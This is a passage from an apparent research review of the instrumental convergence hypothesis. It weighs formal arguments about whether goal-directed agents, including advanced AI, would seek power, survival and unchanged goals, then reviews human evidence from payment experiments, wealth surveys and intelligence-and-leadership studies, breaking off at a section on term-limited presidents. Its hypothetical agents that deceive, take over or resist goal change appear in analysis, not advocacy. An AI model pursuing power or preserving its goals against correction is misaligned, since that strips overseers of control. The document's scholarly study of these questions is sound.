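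Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. In one example, she can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in ten. This agrees with the small case, in which three times out of four the agent preferred three later options to one. But Gallow shows that this tendency isn't a preference for staying alive. Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. Her random desires will often favour roulette because it leads to more possible choices.

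The third bias is towards keeping her present desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia can choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps her desires, and that she will choose *a* if she changes them. She then has two possible worlds to pick from if she keeps her desires, but only one if she changes them. If all three worlds are equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three. Bostrom noticed that people often seem content to let their final goals change. That is hard to reconcile with the one bias that he and Gallow agree on, although people may differ from Sia in many other ways.

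Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the fear of catastrophe. Removing humans might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing decisions on her. Trying to remove them might also leave more to chance, because they might fight back unpredictably. His argument is strong against the claim that random desires alone lead to conquest, but weaker when there is more specific information about the agent. Gallow himself recommends empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

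### Why near-absolute power is different

Tarsney argues that the hypothesis contains what he calls a non-trivial grain of truth. He also considers agents with random goals, but he makes fewer assumptions about how the goals arise. He requires that no outcome starts with an advantage over the others, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected value, and it has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

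How much he can prove depends on what "wider" means. A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that lets it do everything another would and more, but it may have no use for the extra options. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1. Money, energy or computing power might come close to this if they helped with every possible goal. Survival meets at least the weaker condition, provided that a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

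Gallow had complained that results like these make power valuable almost by definition. Tarsney admits that the mathematics is elementary, but replies that it also implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in every direction. But real options are rarely so clearly ordered, because nearly every choice opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

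He does so with a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the outcome it dislikes, to the second, where it has only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So we can't say which position offers more useful power without knowing how easily the agent is satisfied.

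This problem doesn't arise for an agent with absolute power, which can bring about any outcome for certain and so never has to trade one kind of power for another. No other position is better, whatever the agent's goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected value to find it tempting, unless they can already expect very good results without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world like ours, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to that much power, and seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world.

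Ordinary people are a poor test of the strongest version because they have little chance of winning. If he is right, they are also a poor test because the proofs establish least about the kind of choice they face. For the same reason, a defender can't use the proofs to predict that ordinary people, or AI systems with many strong rivals, will try to take over.

### How an agent chooses among its plans

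Turner has become more cautious about what the formal work shows. In his thesis he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also extended the original theorem from optimal agents to "retargetable" decision-making processes. Roughly, a process is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. He argued that useful methods of training AI often have this property, and that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of the possible settings leads to power-seeking.

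The extension answers the complaint that no real agent is optimal, but it also shows that the result depends on how an agent makes decisions. Turner has since argued that convergence depends on what the agent is like, and not only on the world or the set of possible plans. The world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent would give up by sticking to safe ones. Whether the agent accepts that loss depends on what Turner calls its psychology, which includes its goals, habits of thought and anything else that affects what it does next.

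Suppose the most effective plan for a task has a 90% chance of success but requires deceiving people, and the best honest plan has a 70% chance. An agent that cares only about success will choose the deceptive plan, while one that refuses to deceive will choose the honest plan and fail more often. Both agents have the same plans available, so we can't tell from the plans alone which kind of agent we will get.

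A defender can reply that danger would still be a sensible first guess if nearly all the plans for achieving some ambitious goal were dangerous, and that an agent would need some particular feature to avoid it. That is fair, and Turner doesn't claim that advanced AI would be safe. But the reply depends on the assumption that agents choose more or less indiscriminately among the plans that would succeed, which is itself a claim about psychology. People clearly don't choose that way. For example, most people who need money never seriously consider robbery, so counting the ways to get rich would be a bad guide to what they will do.

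### The premises that a convergence argument needs

Defenders of instrumental convergence can derive a prediction from the mathematics only by making assumptions about the agents in question. How much they have to assume depends on which of the three versions of the hypothesis they defend.

| What the argument must establish | Goal Realization | Goal Pursuit | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
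| How goals are distributed | Many possible goals would benefit from the same means | Many of the goals that agents actually have would benefit | Many agents have goals that would benefit greatly from permanent control over everyone else |
| How agents choose plans | Nothing | Agents notice useful means and often act on them | Agents consider taking control and don't rule it out |
| How strongly other values weigh | Nothing | Not strongly enough to make agents refuse means that are cheap and harmless | Too weakly to outweigh the harm to everyone else |
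| What chance of success agents have | Nothing, since the claim is about what would help if they had it | Enough to repay the effort | Enough to justify the risk of defeat and whatever they could have had by cooperating |

The proofs deal mainly with how goals are distributed, assuming we know nothing about which goals an agent has. They also assume that agents choose the plan that scores highest, or at least that changing an agent's goal would change what it does. They include almost nothing about how strong an agent's other values are. Tarsney discusses agents that are averse to seeking power and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it. That may be reasonable for a machine nobody has studied, but it would be strange to assume it about people, whom we have observed for thousands of years.

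If a person has a good chance of taking power and still declines, her goals, her way of choosing or her other values must explain why. A defender of instrumental convergence would then have to show that artificial agents differ from her in one of these. Tarsney leaves to future work the calculation of how likely agents with a more limited chance are to seek power when failure would be very bad for them.

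## Measuring how far people seek power and resources

Very few people get a good chance of taking power. However, researchers have offered thousands of people a little control over a lottery or a stranger's earnings and recorded how much they would pay for it. Other researchers have asked people how rich they would like to be.

What a study shows about instrumental convergence depends on which want it measures. Wanting control over one's own life is close to wanting the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so it bears on Goal Pursuit. Wanting control over other people bears only loosely on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because someone who enjoys setting a stranger's pay for an afternoon may not want to rule anybody for life. Wanting unlimited resources bears on versions of the hypothesis that predict people will keep acquiring more, whatever their goal. A person can have any one of these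 wants without the others. For example, someone may value independence but have no interest in wealth or in giving orders.

A study also has to separate power wanted as a means, which the hypothesis predicts, from power wanted for its own sake, although people with either motive may behave alike for years. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drew this distinction in 1938, in a passage that *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes at length. A man who wants power as a means first has some other desire, such as getting a law passed, and goes into politics to satisfy it, whereas one who wants power as an end adopts whichever programme seems most likely to bring him success.

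### Paying to make one's own choices

Economists can test whether people value power for its own sake by removing its other benefits and seeing whether people will still pay for it. In one experiment, people often kept control of a decision even though both sides would have earned more if they had handed it over, but fear of regret might explain some of this. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, later gave participants the right to set the effort in a project that affected other people's earnings as well as their own. They found that people valued this right for itself, beyond what it earned them. They acknowledged that their design could not show whether participants wanted to affect someone else's earnings or to stop someone else from affecting theirs.

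In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) isolated the wish to make one's own choices. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same while the researchers adjusted the top prize of the other until she liked the two equally. They then asked how much she would pay to choose between those two herself rather than have another person choose for her. Since she liked both equally, choosing could not get her a better lottery, so anything she paid was for the choice itself.

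Of the 1,422 online participants, 53.8% paid to choose, giving up an average of 14% of the lottery's expected value. But 27.1% paid to have the other person choose, giving up 9% on average. If the researchers misjudged which lotteries some people liked equally, choosing would still have been of some use to those people. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the average payment was about the same among the 49% whose choices were highly consistent.

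In another version, a coin toss replaced the other person. The average payment fell by half, although 46.7% of participants still paid something. So people seem to have been paying partly to avoid having someone else decide for them. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that this preference for making one's own choices is widespread in the general population of nine countries, though it differs starkly between them.

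People also endorse freedom of choice when they have nothing to gain from it. *Freedom counts* (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options as spectators. The overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and most ranked the sets by size in some way, much as the mathematical definitions of power do. However, respondents were judging what is good, and they gave up nothing to do so.

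### Paying to decide for other people

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, designed an experiment in which power over another person could bring no material benefit. In their "Power Game", player A can accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for player B, an anonymous stranger, or pay to set B's earnings at anything from nothing to $16.30. The price varies by round, from minus 25 cents (A receives money for taking the power) to $2.

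Someone might pay because she wants B to have more or less money, without caring who decides the amount, so the game has a second part. Suppose A paid $1 and gave B $15, leaving herself $11.30. She now chooses between two fixed payouts, either the same $11.30 for her and $15 for B, or $12.30 each. If she wanted B to have the $15, she should choose the first. If she chooses $12.30 each, she must have paid the dollar to be the one who decides.

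The players were 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. About 28% paid for power and then abandoned the results they had paid for, and roughly another 8% valued both the power and the result. About 47% never paid in either part. Those who cared only about power gave up more than a tenth of their potential earnings for it, and the amounts they then gave B covered almost the whole range from nothing to the maximum. By contrast, nearly all the students who cared about B's earnings gave the maximum every time.

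Pikulina and Tergiman tried to rule out other explanations. For example, everyone had to type something after each decision, so that nobody would pay just to have something to do. The most informative checks changed what the payment bought. When a charity took B's place, hardly anyone still paid for power alone, although the range of amounts was the same. The same thing happened when paying meant that a computer would pick B's earnings at random. These students were paying to decide what happened to a person, rather than for extra options as such or for having some effect on the world.

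In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let people choose how much power to buy. Players could spend up to $2 of their $12.30, and the more they spent, the more they could change a partner's earnings. For example, if a dollar lets a player raise those earnings by up to $2 and she raises them by only $1, she has spent 50 cents on options she didn't use. Players often bought more power than they used. Many also bought as much power when it applied only to worthless points as when it applied to money.

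Very few of these players seem to have wanted conquest, however. Gidseg classed 28% of players as benevolent, because they never lowered a partner's earnings, and 10% as malevolent, because they never raised them. Another 37% did each at least once, and 24% bought power at most once. Many people like deciding other people's outcomes, but most of them don't mainly use that power to do harm.

In the Power Game, player A always has some influence over B and pays for more. Gomez-Martinez and Herz instead compared having power over others with having none. Their participants divided points between two strangers, which did not affect their own earnings. They could give both strangers 2,000 points, or give one 3,000 and the other an amount that the researchers varied until the participant liked the two divisions equally. Each participant then said how much they would pay to choose between those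 two divisions for two new strangers, rather than leave the choice to a delegate. The researchers recruited 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal, and found such a pair of divisions for 1,514 of them.

Since Freundt and colleagues used the same method for people's own choices, the results can go side by side.

| What participants could pay to decide | Paid to decide | Paid nothing | Paid to have someone else decide | Average payment |
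|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which lottery they would get themselves (Freundt and colleagues) | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% of the lottery's expected value |
| How many points two strangers would get (Gomez-Martinez and Herz) | 41.4% | 39.8% | 18.8% | 2.5% of the sum they had to spend |

The average payments are shares of different things, so they don't show that people want autonomy twice as much as power over others. But more people were indifferent to deciding for strangers than to deciding for themselves, which is roughly what one would expect.

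The 41.4% who paid to decide for strangers showed an intrinsic motive, because the researchers had removed every other reason to pay. That gives some support to Pinker's explanation of human dominance, which relies on such motives.

However, the 39.8% of participants who paid nothing aren't counterexamples to instrumental convergence. Someone who wants power only as a means has no reason to buy power that gets her nothing, so these participants behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Their choice doesn't show that they have no interest in power.

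The 18.8% of participants who paid to avoid deciding have an intrinsic aversion to power over others, so they would seek it only if its usefulness outweighed that aversion. Tarsney suggested treating an unknown agent as being just as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it, but among the study's participants, attraction was more than twice as common as aversion.

All of these experiments separate intrinsic from instrumental motives by making the power useless. They are good at detecting an intrinsic motive, but they can't measure how hard people would work for power that was useful to them. Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their study can't compare the strength of the two motives.

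### Whether the wish for power can be satisfied

An instrumental desire for power should fade once people have what they wanted the power for, just as the woman's reason to save would fade once her sister lived next door. Two groups of psychologists have studied whether people's desire for power over others fades like this.

*It's All About Control*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and her colleagues. They found that people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people with plenty of choice sought power less. They attribute this to a need for personal control, which either power or choice can meet.

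In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, published in 2016, Joris Lammers and colleagues separated two sides of a powerful position, influence and autonomy. A manager has influence because she can tell other people what to do, and autonomy because fewer people tell her what to do. People who experienced their power as autonomy wanted more of it, while the experience of influence over others didn't predict the desire for power. Gaining autonomy also satisfied that desire, but gaining influence did not. The same pattern appeared in both the experiments and the correlational studies.

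This can be consistent with the Power Game, even though over a third of students there paid for influence that gave them no autonomy. A sizeable minority may enjoy deciding for others when it costs a dollar, while the wish for a powerful position, which takes years to reach, mostly reflects a wish for independence.

The results suggest that many people want power over others as a means, which is the kind of motive Goal Pursuit requires. But they give only limited support to convergence, which requires people with many *different* final goals to pursue the same means. Here people may share a single final goal, running their own lives, and Freundt and colleagues' participants did value making their own choices for its own sake. But people may also want autonomy because it would help them paint, travel or raise children as they like, in which case autonomy would be a convergent instrumental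 goal in Bostrom's sense. Neither group of psychologists set out to test this.

People's desire for power has a limit. A person whose boss and neighbours leave her alone may have as much power as she wants, and the more autonomy people have, the less they seem to want control over others. This fits poorly with any version of the hypothesis that predicts endless acquisition. It also means that people's restraint depends partly on how much freedom others already allow them.

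### Empowerment and a video game

The experiments so far offer people one kind of control at a time. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology also use a general measure called empowerment, which comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, starts from the thought that, everything else being equal, it is better to keep one's options open. It defines an agent's empowerment by how much its actions can affect what it later senses. In symbols, the empowerment of a state *s* is

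E(*s*) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *A*, of I(*A*; *S′*)

*A* is an action or sequence of actions starting from *s*, and *S′* is what the agent senses afterwards. Their mutual information, I(*A*; *S′*), is the number of bits of information we gain about *S′* by learning *A*. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none. For example, a person who can walk through any of eight doors into eight different rooms has three bits of empowerment.

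Empowerment requires control as well as variety. A lift with one button for up and one for down gives its passenger one bit of empowerment if it always goes the right way. If it goes the wrong way 11% of the time, she has about half a bit. If it goes the wrong way half the time, she has none, even though she may still end up on either floor.

Turner and colleagues' measure of power averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals. Empowerment leaves out goals, which makes it easier to calculate but less informative about what an agent would want. Thorstad's agent would have about 3.2 bits of empowerment if it could choose between nine distinguishable ways of counting sheep in Dreamland, the same as if it could choose between nine distinguishable ways of running a country. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026)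 brings goals back in by comparing a person's empowerment with the number of bits needed to single out one of N possible goals, which is three bits for eight equally likely goals.

Empowerment seems to help people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. These results bear on Goal Realization because they concern what helps people succeed. To test Goal Pursuit, we need to know whether people seek empowerment.

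*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 more complex objects. They could combine things at random, or favour objects that look likely to combine with many others. Brändle and colleagues found that players explored partly by seeking empowerment, which means they leaned towards actions that would open up more possibilities.

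This is a very large sample of people who chose to play, and it shows option-seeking where nobody else's interests are at stake. But it doesn't separate the two kinds of motive. Players may pick an object that combines with many others because it helps them discover more objects, which is more or less the point of the game, or they may simply enjoy having possibilities open. A variation could tell these apart by announcing that the next move is the last. Someone who still picked the most versatile object would have to like it for its own sake, because she would have no later moves in which to use it.

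A second variation would test the hypothesis more directly. Researchers could give each player a different object to make and see whether they all began by collecting the same versatile objects. If they did, and stopped collecting them when their targets were close, people with different goals would be converging on the same means.

### How much money people say they want

Economists commonly assume that people want unlimited resources. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this on 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents. They asked people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. According to their CUSP article, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, an amount that would have made the respondent the richest person in the world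 at the time. Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion, and most chose $10 million or less. Cosmos, a science magazine, reports that a majority chose $10 million or less in 86% of the countries. In some countries, the ideal was as low as $1 million.

These amounts cover a whole life. Spread over fifty years, $10 million is $200,000 a year, far more than most people in the world earn. The answers are therefore compatible with Goal Pursuit, which is only the claim that people with different goals will want money, but they count against the stronger claim that people want as much as they can get.

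One advantage of this design is that people were told to ignore any practical difficulty in getting the money. Their answers therefore shouldn't reflect Gallow's reason for not trying to become a billionaire, which is that it would take too much time and might fail. If people still stop at $10 million, either more money would add little to the life they want or they expect great wealth to bring trouble.

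However, the survey asked about the respondent's ideal *life*. A nurse might need $1 million for the life she wants but have a use for $100 billion if her goal were to end malaria. People with large unselfish goals could therefore give modest answers, even though those are the goals that could always use more resources. So the survey is better evidence about personal comfort than about everything people might do with money.

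The answers also varied by culture. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* describes unlimited wants as less common in Britain, which is individualist and concerned with equality. China was an anomaly because few people there had unlimited wants, even though its culture is collectivist and accepts inequality. If a society's norms can change how much people say they want, their answers probably reflect more than a calculation of what money would do for them.

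Bain and Bongiorno report that economists who responded to the survey pointed to American data as evidence that wants are insatiable. On this view, people always want something new once they have what they wanted. Someone who names $1 million today may name $10 million once she has it, and a survey that asks each person only once would miss this. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that the earlier research relied on highly selective parts of the data. They analyse the whole set, which covers 11,865 people over 16 years.

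A more basic worry is that people give up nothing by turning down $100 billion in a questionnaire, and may feel pleasantly modest for doing so. Few lottery winners would probably hand back everything above the sum they once gave as their ideal. Economists therefore distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones, which they infer from what people do when something is at stake.

Questionnaire answers do not always predict how much people will pay for control. Freundt and colleagues gave participants standard psychological questionnaires, including one on how much they like being in control, and found no relation between their answers and what they paid to make their own choice. Gomez-Martinez and Herz did find a link for power over others. Participants who paid more to decide for strangers expressed more favourable views of authoritarian government and scored higher on social dominance orientation,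 a questionnaire measure of support for hierarchy between groups. They also gave less weight to equality when dividing the points.

People's behaviour is an imperfect guide too. In ordinary life, a man who works seventy hours a week may love money or have debts. The payment experiments avoid this problem, but their stakes are only a dollar or two. Nobody has measured what ordinary people would do if offered a great deal of power without having to give anything up, and the few people who have had that offer are not a random sample.

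### Survival and keeping one's goals

Most people go to great lengths to stay alive, but as Bostrom noted, survival is usually one of their final goals. Small children back away from cliff edges before they have any plans that a fall would spoil, and many old people who have done everything they set out to do still want to keep living. Some people accept death to save their children or further a cause. This is consistent with valuing survival instrumentally, but also with valuing it as one final goal among several.

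People's attitude to their own goals is harder for a defender of instrumental convergence to explain. Bostrom and Gallow both found reason to expect agents to keep their goals, yet people often accept that their values will change. A devoted mountaineer may decide to have children, knowing that he will probably care less about mountains afterwards, and he may look forward to that change. Students go to university partly to find out what they will come to care about.

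People do sometimes protect their current values. A recovering gambler may ask a casino to ban him so that he can't act on a desire he expects to return, and some religious communities limit contact with outsiders to protect their members' faith. People may also put up with changes in their values because they don't foresee them or can't easily prevent them. But the mountaineer foresees the change and could easily avoid it. He probably wants his life to go well by whatever standards he will have at the time, so becoming someone who prefers picnics doesn't feel like a defeat. An agent that cared only about the number of mountains it climbed would have no such reason to welcome the change.

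## Checking whether more intelligent people seek more power

Bostrom expected convergence to become clearer as intelligence increases. We can test this without knowing how ambitious people are on average. If people seek power because they have worked out that it is useful, those who are better at working things out should seek more of it, other things being equal. If they seek it because of an intrinsic motive instead, as Pinker thinks, we have no particular reason to expect ambition to rise with intelligence.

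In his social media post, LeCun denied any link between intelligence and the drive to dominate. He said that the smartest people don't get power over everyone else, and that they aren't the ones who want it. Either claim could be true without the other. A brilliant but awkward man may want to lead his party and never get the chance, and a dull heir may inherit a company he doesn't want to run. Instrumental convergence is about what agents pursue, so the claim about wanting power matters more here, but most of the evidence is about who gets it.

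### Leaders' test scores

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure rose to 0.27 after they allowed for samples in which intelligence varied less than it does in the general population. Both correlations are weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 57% of people with above-average intelligence are also above average in leadership, compared with 50% if there were no link. The correlation was stronger when researchers relied on impressions of a person's intelligence than when they used written tests, so part of it may come from people assuming that leaders are clever.

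Swedish records are better evidence about real positions of power. For decades, the army tested the cognitive ability of nearly every man at about 18, so his later career can't have affected his score. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with the middle fifth of men getting 5 and the top 4% getting 9.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these scores to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. The scores covered only men born from 1951 to 1980, who averaged 5.1. Council candidates who failed to win a seat averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. On the usual IQ scale, the members of parliament were about 13 points above the average man. Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by a margin 70% as large as their margin over the population, so family background explains only part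 of the difference.

However, ability doesn't always rise with power. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet the mayors scored lower.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom had run a company. The median chief executive of a large company (with assets of at least about $1.3 billion) had higher cognitive ability than 83% of men and higher noncognitive ability than 92%. Army psychologists judged noncognitive ability in an interview, giving higher marks to men who were independent, outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. It had nearly twice as much weight as cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 of an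 IQ point.

Adams and colleagues also report that 17% of the large-company chief executives were in the top 4% of men for cognitive ability, so such men were about four times as common among these chief executives as among men in general. Most of the chief executives were still outside the top 4%, which fits Zador and LeCun's remark in Scientific American that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest, at least if we judge the seekers by those who succeed. But very clever people are rare, so they are a minority in almost any large group, even one they are unusually likely to join.

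### Earnings at the top

Income is a rough measure of the resources a person has gathered. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's cognitive tests. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or 115 on the usual IQ scale. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023), in its account of the research, suggests that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top, and cautions that the study covers only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

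Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau in Finland and didn't find it. His main comparison was between men's military test scores and their earnings from age 35 to 45, and it showed average ability rising faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th percentile for cognitive ability, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. The paper is a very preliminary draft, and he calls the difference between the two countries a mystery.

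Neither result shows how much money anyone wanted. Employers pay for ability, so able men would probably earn more even if they cared less about money than other men did. If there is a plateau, the most able men might have lost interest in earning more, or pay at the top might depend heavily on luck.

### Who wants power

The Swedish men who ran for a council seat and lost offer a little evidence about the desire for power. They scored about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average man, so more intelligent men seem to have been somewhat more willing to run. Few of them probably did it for the money, since most Swedish councillors work in their spare time and are paid only for meetings. Even in local parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, politicians were considerably smarter than the average citizen.

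This counts slightly against LeCun, but a party had already chosen to put these men on its list, and we don't know what each of them wanted. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, earlier research suggests that people enter Swedish politics mainly because they care about policy or enjoy mixing with others who do. Instrumental convergence predicts that people will seek office as a means to something else, which describes a man who stands because he wants better schools but not one who stands because he likes the meetings.

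Psychologists have also asked whether intelligent people are more manipulative. Machiavellianism is a personality trait marked by calculated deception and manipulation of others, and psychologists group it with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad". *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to exploit others, and the opposite "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage. It found no consistent relation between intelligence and any of the three traits across 48 independent samples, so it supported neither hypothesis.

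The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, according to Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, though O'Boyle and colleagues found that the results varied somewhat with people's age and sex, the type of sample and the test of ability. Clearer Thinking gives a range of −0.06 to 0.08 for *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a later analysis of 143 studies. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, the correlation between IQ and Machiavellianism was −0.02.

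Of these findings, this one fits LeCun's view best. Manipulating people is often useful, so if intelligence made people more willing to do whatever is useful, Machiavellianism should rise with it. Perhaps it doesn't because most people's other values rule out deceit even if they are clever, as Thorstad's values rule out robbing a bank. But intelligent manipulators also have good reason to give innocent answers on a questionnaire. People can also want power without being manipulative. Someone who hopes to run a hospital, for example, may plan to get there by being good at her job.

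None of these studies measured the desire for power itself, and measures of broad traits can miss a link between intelligence and a narrower trait. In a meta-analysis of personality and intelligence, Anglim and colleagues (2022) found that narrow facets of personality explained more than twice as much variance as broad traits.

The Finnish military may already have more direct evidence, because it tests conscripts' cognitive ability and also gives them a personality test that includes a score for "leadership motivation". Terviö reports a correlation of 0.41 between cognitive and noncognitive ability, but his noncognitive measure combines eight scores, weighted by how well they predict earnings, so we can't tell from it whether men with higher cognitive ability were more motivated to lead. Anyone with access to the data could check this.

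### Selection by voters, parties and boards

Getting a powerful job usually requires the approval of other people, who may prefer clever candidates. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 very intelligent people stand for office, compared with 100 out of 1,000 people of average intelligence. If parties accept 40% of the very intelligent candidates and 10% of the others, 20 very intelligent people and 10 people of average intelligence take office. The very intelligent people are then twice as likely to hold office, even though they were half as likely to seek it.

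Something like this probably happens in Sweden. Dal Bó and colleagues found that candidates higher on a party's ballot list generally had higher ability, which suggests that parties promote their abler members. Company boards may do the same. Adams and colleagues found that founders, who don't need a board to hire them, scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on the army's measures than chief executives of companies outside family ownership.

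Selection could also work against the most intelligent people. John Antonakis of the University of Lausanne and his colleagues studied 379 mid-level leaders, with an average IQ of 111, in 30 mainly European countries. They found evidence that very high intelligence can make a leader less effective (described in Fradera, 2017, for the British Psychological Society). If voters and boards notice this, they may turn down some very bright people who badly want to lead.

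### Other careers and cheaper means

Able people also give up more by going into politics. Some economic models therefore predict that politics will attract the less able, and Dal Bó and colleagues were surprised to find the opposite. But they found the highest scores in other professions. The table gives averages for 2011. The leadership score comes from the army psychologists' interview, and both scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980.

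| Occupation in Sweden | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

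Doctors had the highest cognitive scores, but they earned slightly less than mayors and don't govern anybody. This is a problem for any version of the hypothesis that predicts people will use their intelligence to get as much money and power as possible. It is much less of a problem for Goal Pursuit, because a doctor has a secure income and skills that almost everyone values. If she most wants to cure people, a medical degree is also more useful to her than a council seat.

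A talented person may also have easier ways to get what power would bring, such as autonomy, which satisfied people's desire for power in studies by Lammers and colleagues. A good lawyer may already have enough freedom at work, while a colleague with fewer options might have to become the boss to get it. If so, better reasoning about means could lead intelligent people to seek *less* power over others, and a study that found no correlation between intelligence and power-seeking would not reveal this.

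The bias can also go the other way. Suppose two women would each gain 100 units of value from being mayor and lose 20 by campaigning. If the more able woman has a 30% chance of winning and the other a 10% chance, only the more able one has good reason to stand. She may therefore seek power when the other doesn't, even if both want it equally and are equally aware that it is useful.

### The narrow range of human intelligence

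Nearly every adult can see that money and influence are useful, so extra intelligence may not help much in noticing it. Similarly, people with perfect eyesight are probably no better than people with slightly weak eyesight at noticing a bus coming towards them, even though noticing it depends on sight. So even if intelligence and power-seeking were uncorrelated among people, intelligence could still have a strong effect in agents far less or far more intelligent than any person. For instance, a far more intelligent agent might find safe routes to power that no human could think of.

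This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis. But if differences in human intelligence are too small to test whether better reasoning leads to more power-seeking, the high scores of Swedish members of parliament don't support the hypothesis much either.

### How far LeCun's claim holds up

LeCun is wrong about who gets power, at least in Sweden, if he means that intelligence makes no difference. His claim is better supported if he means that most leaders aren't exceptionally clever and that other traits often matter more. He may be right about who wants power, but the studies of Machiavellianism support only the related claim that intelligent people are no more manipulative than others.

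Even a good study of who wants power would leave much of the dispute open. If it found no correlation between intelligence and wanting power, a defender of instrumental convergence could reply that intelligent people have other careers open to them, or that nearly everyone sees about equally well that power is useful. If it found a positive correlation, a critic could attribute it to intelligent people's better odds of winning power.

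A modified version of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's payment experiment could avoid several of these problems. Researchers could give participants a reasoning test and then offer them the same power in two games. Everyone would face the same price and have the same chance of getting it. In one game the power would be useless, as it was in the original experiment. In the other it would help participants reach a goal of their own, but they would have to think several steps ahead to see how. If reasoning about how to reach a goal leads people to seek power, the better reasoners should pay more than the others when the power is useful, but not when it is useless.

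## Examining people and groups with a real chance of taking power

Ordinary people rarely get a chance to rule others, so presidents nearing the end of their last permitted term are a fairer test of the hypothesis. They have a great deal of power, they are supposed to give it up on a known date, and some of them are strong enough to keep it.

### Presidents who reach a term limit

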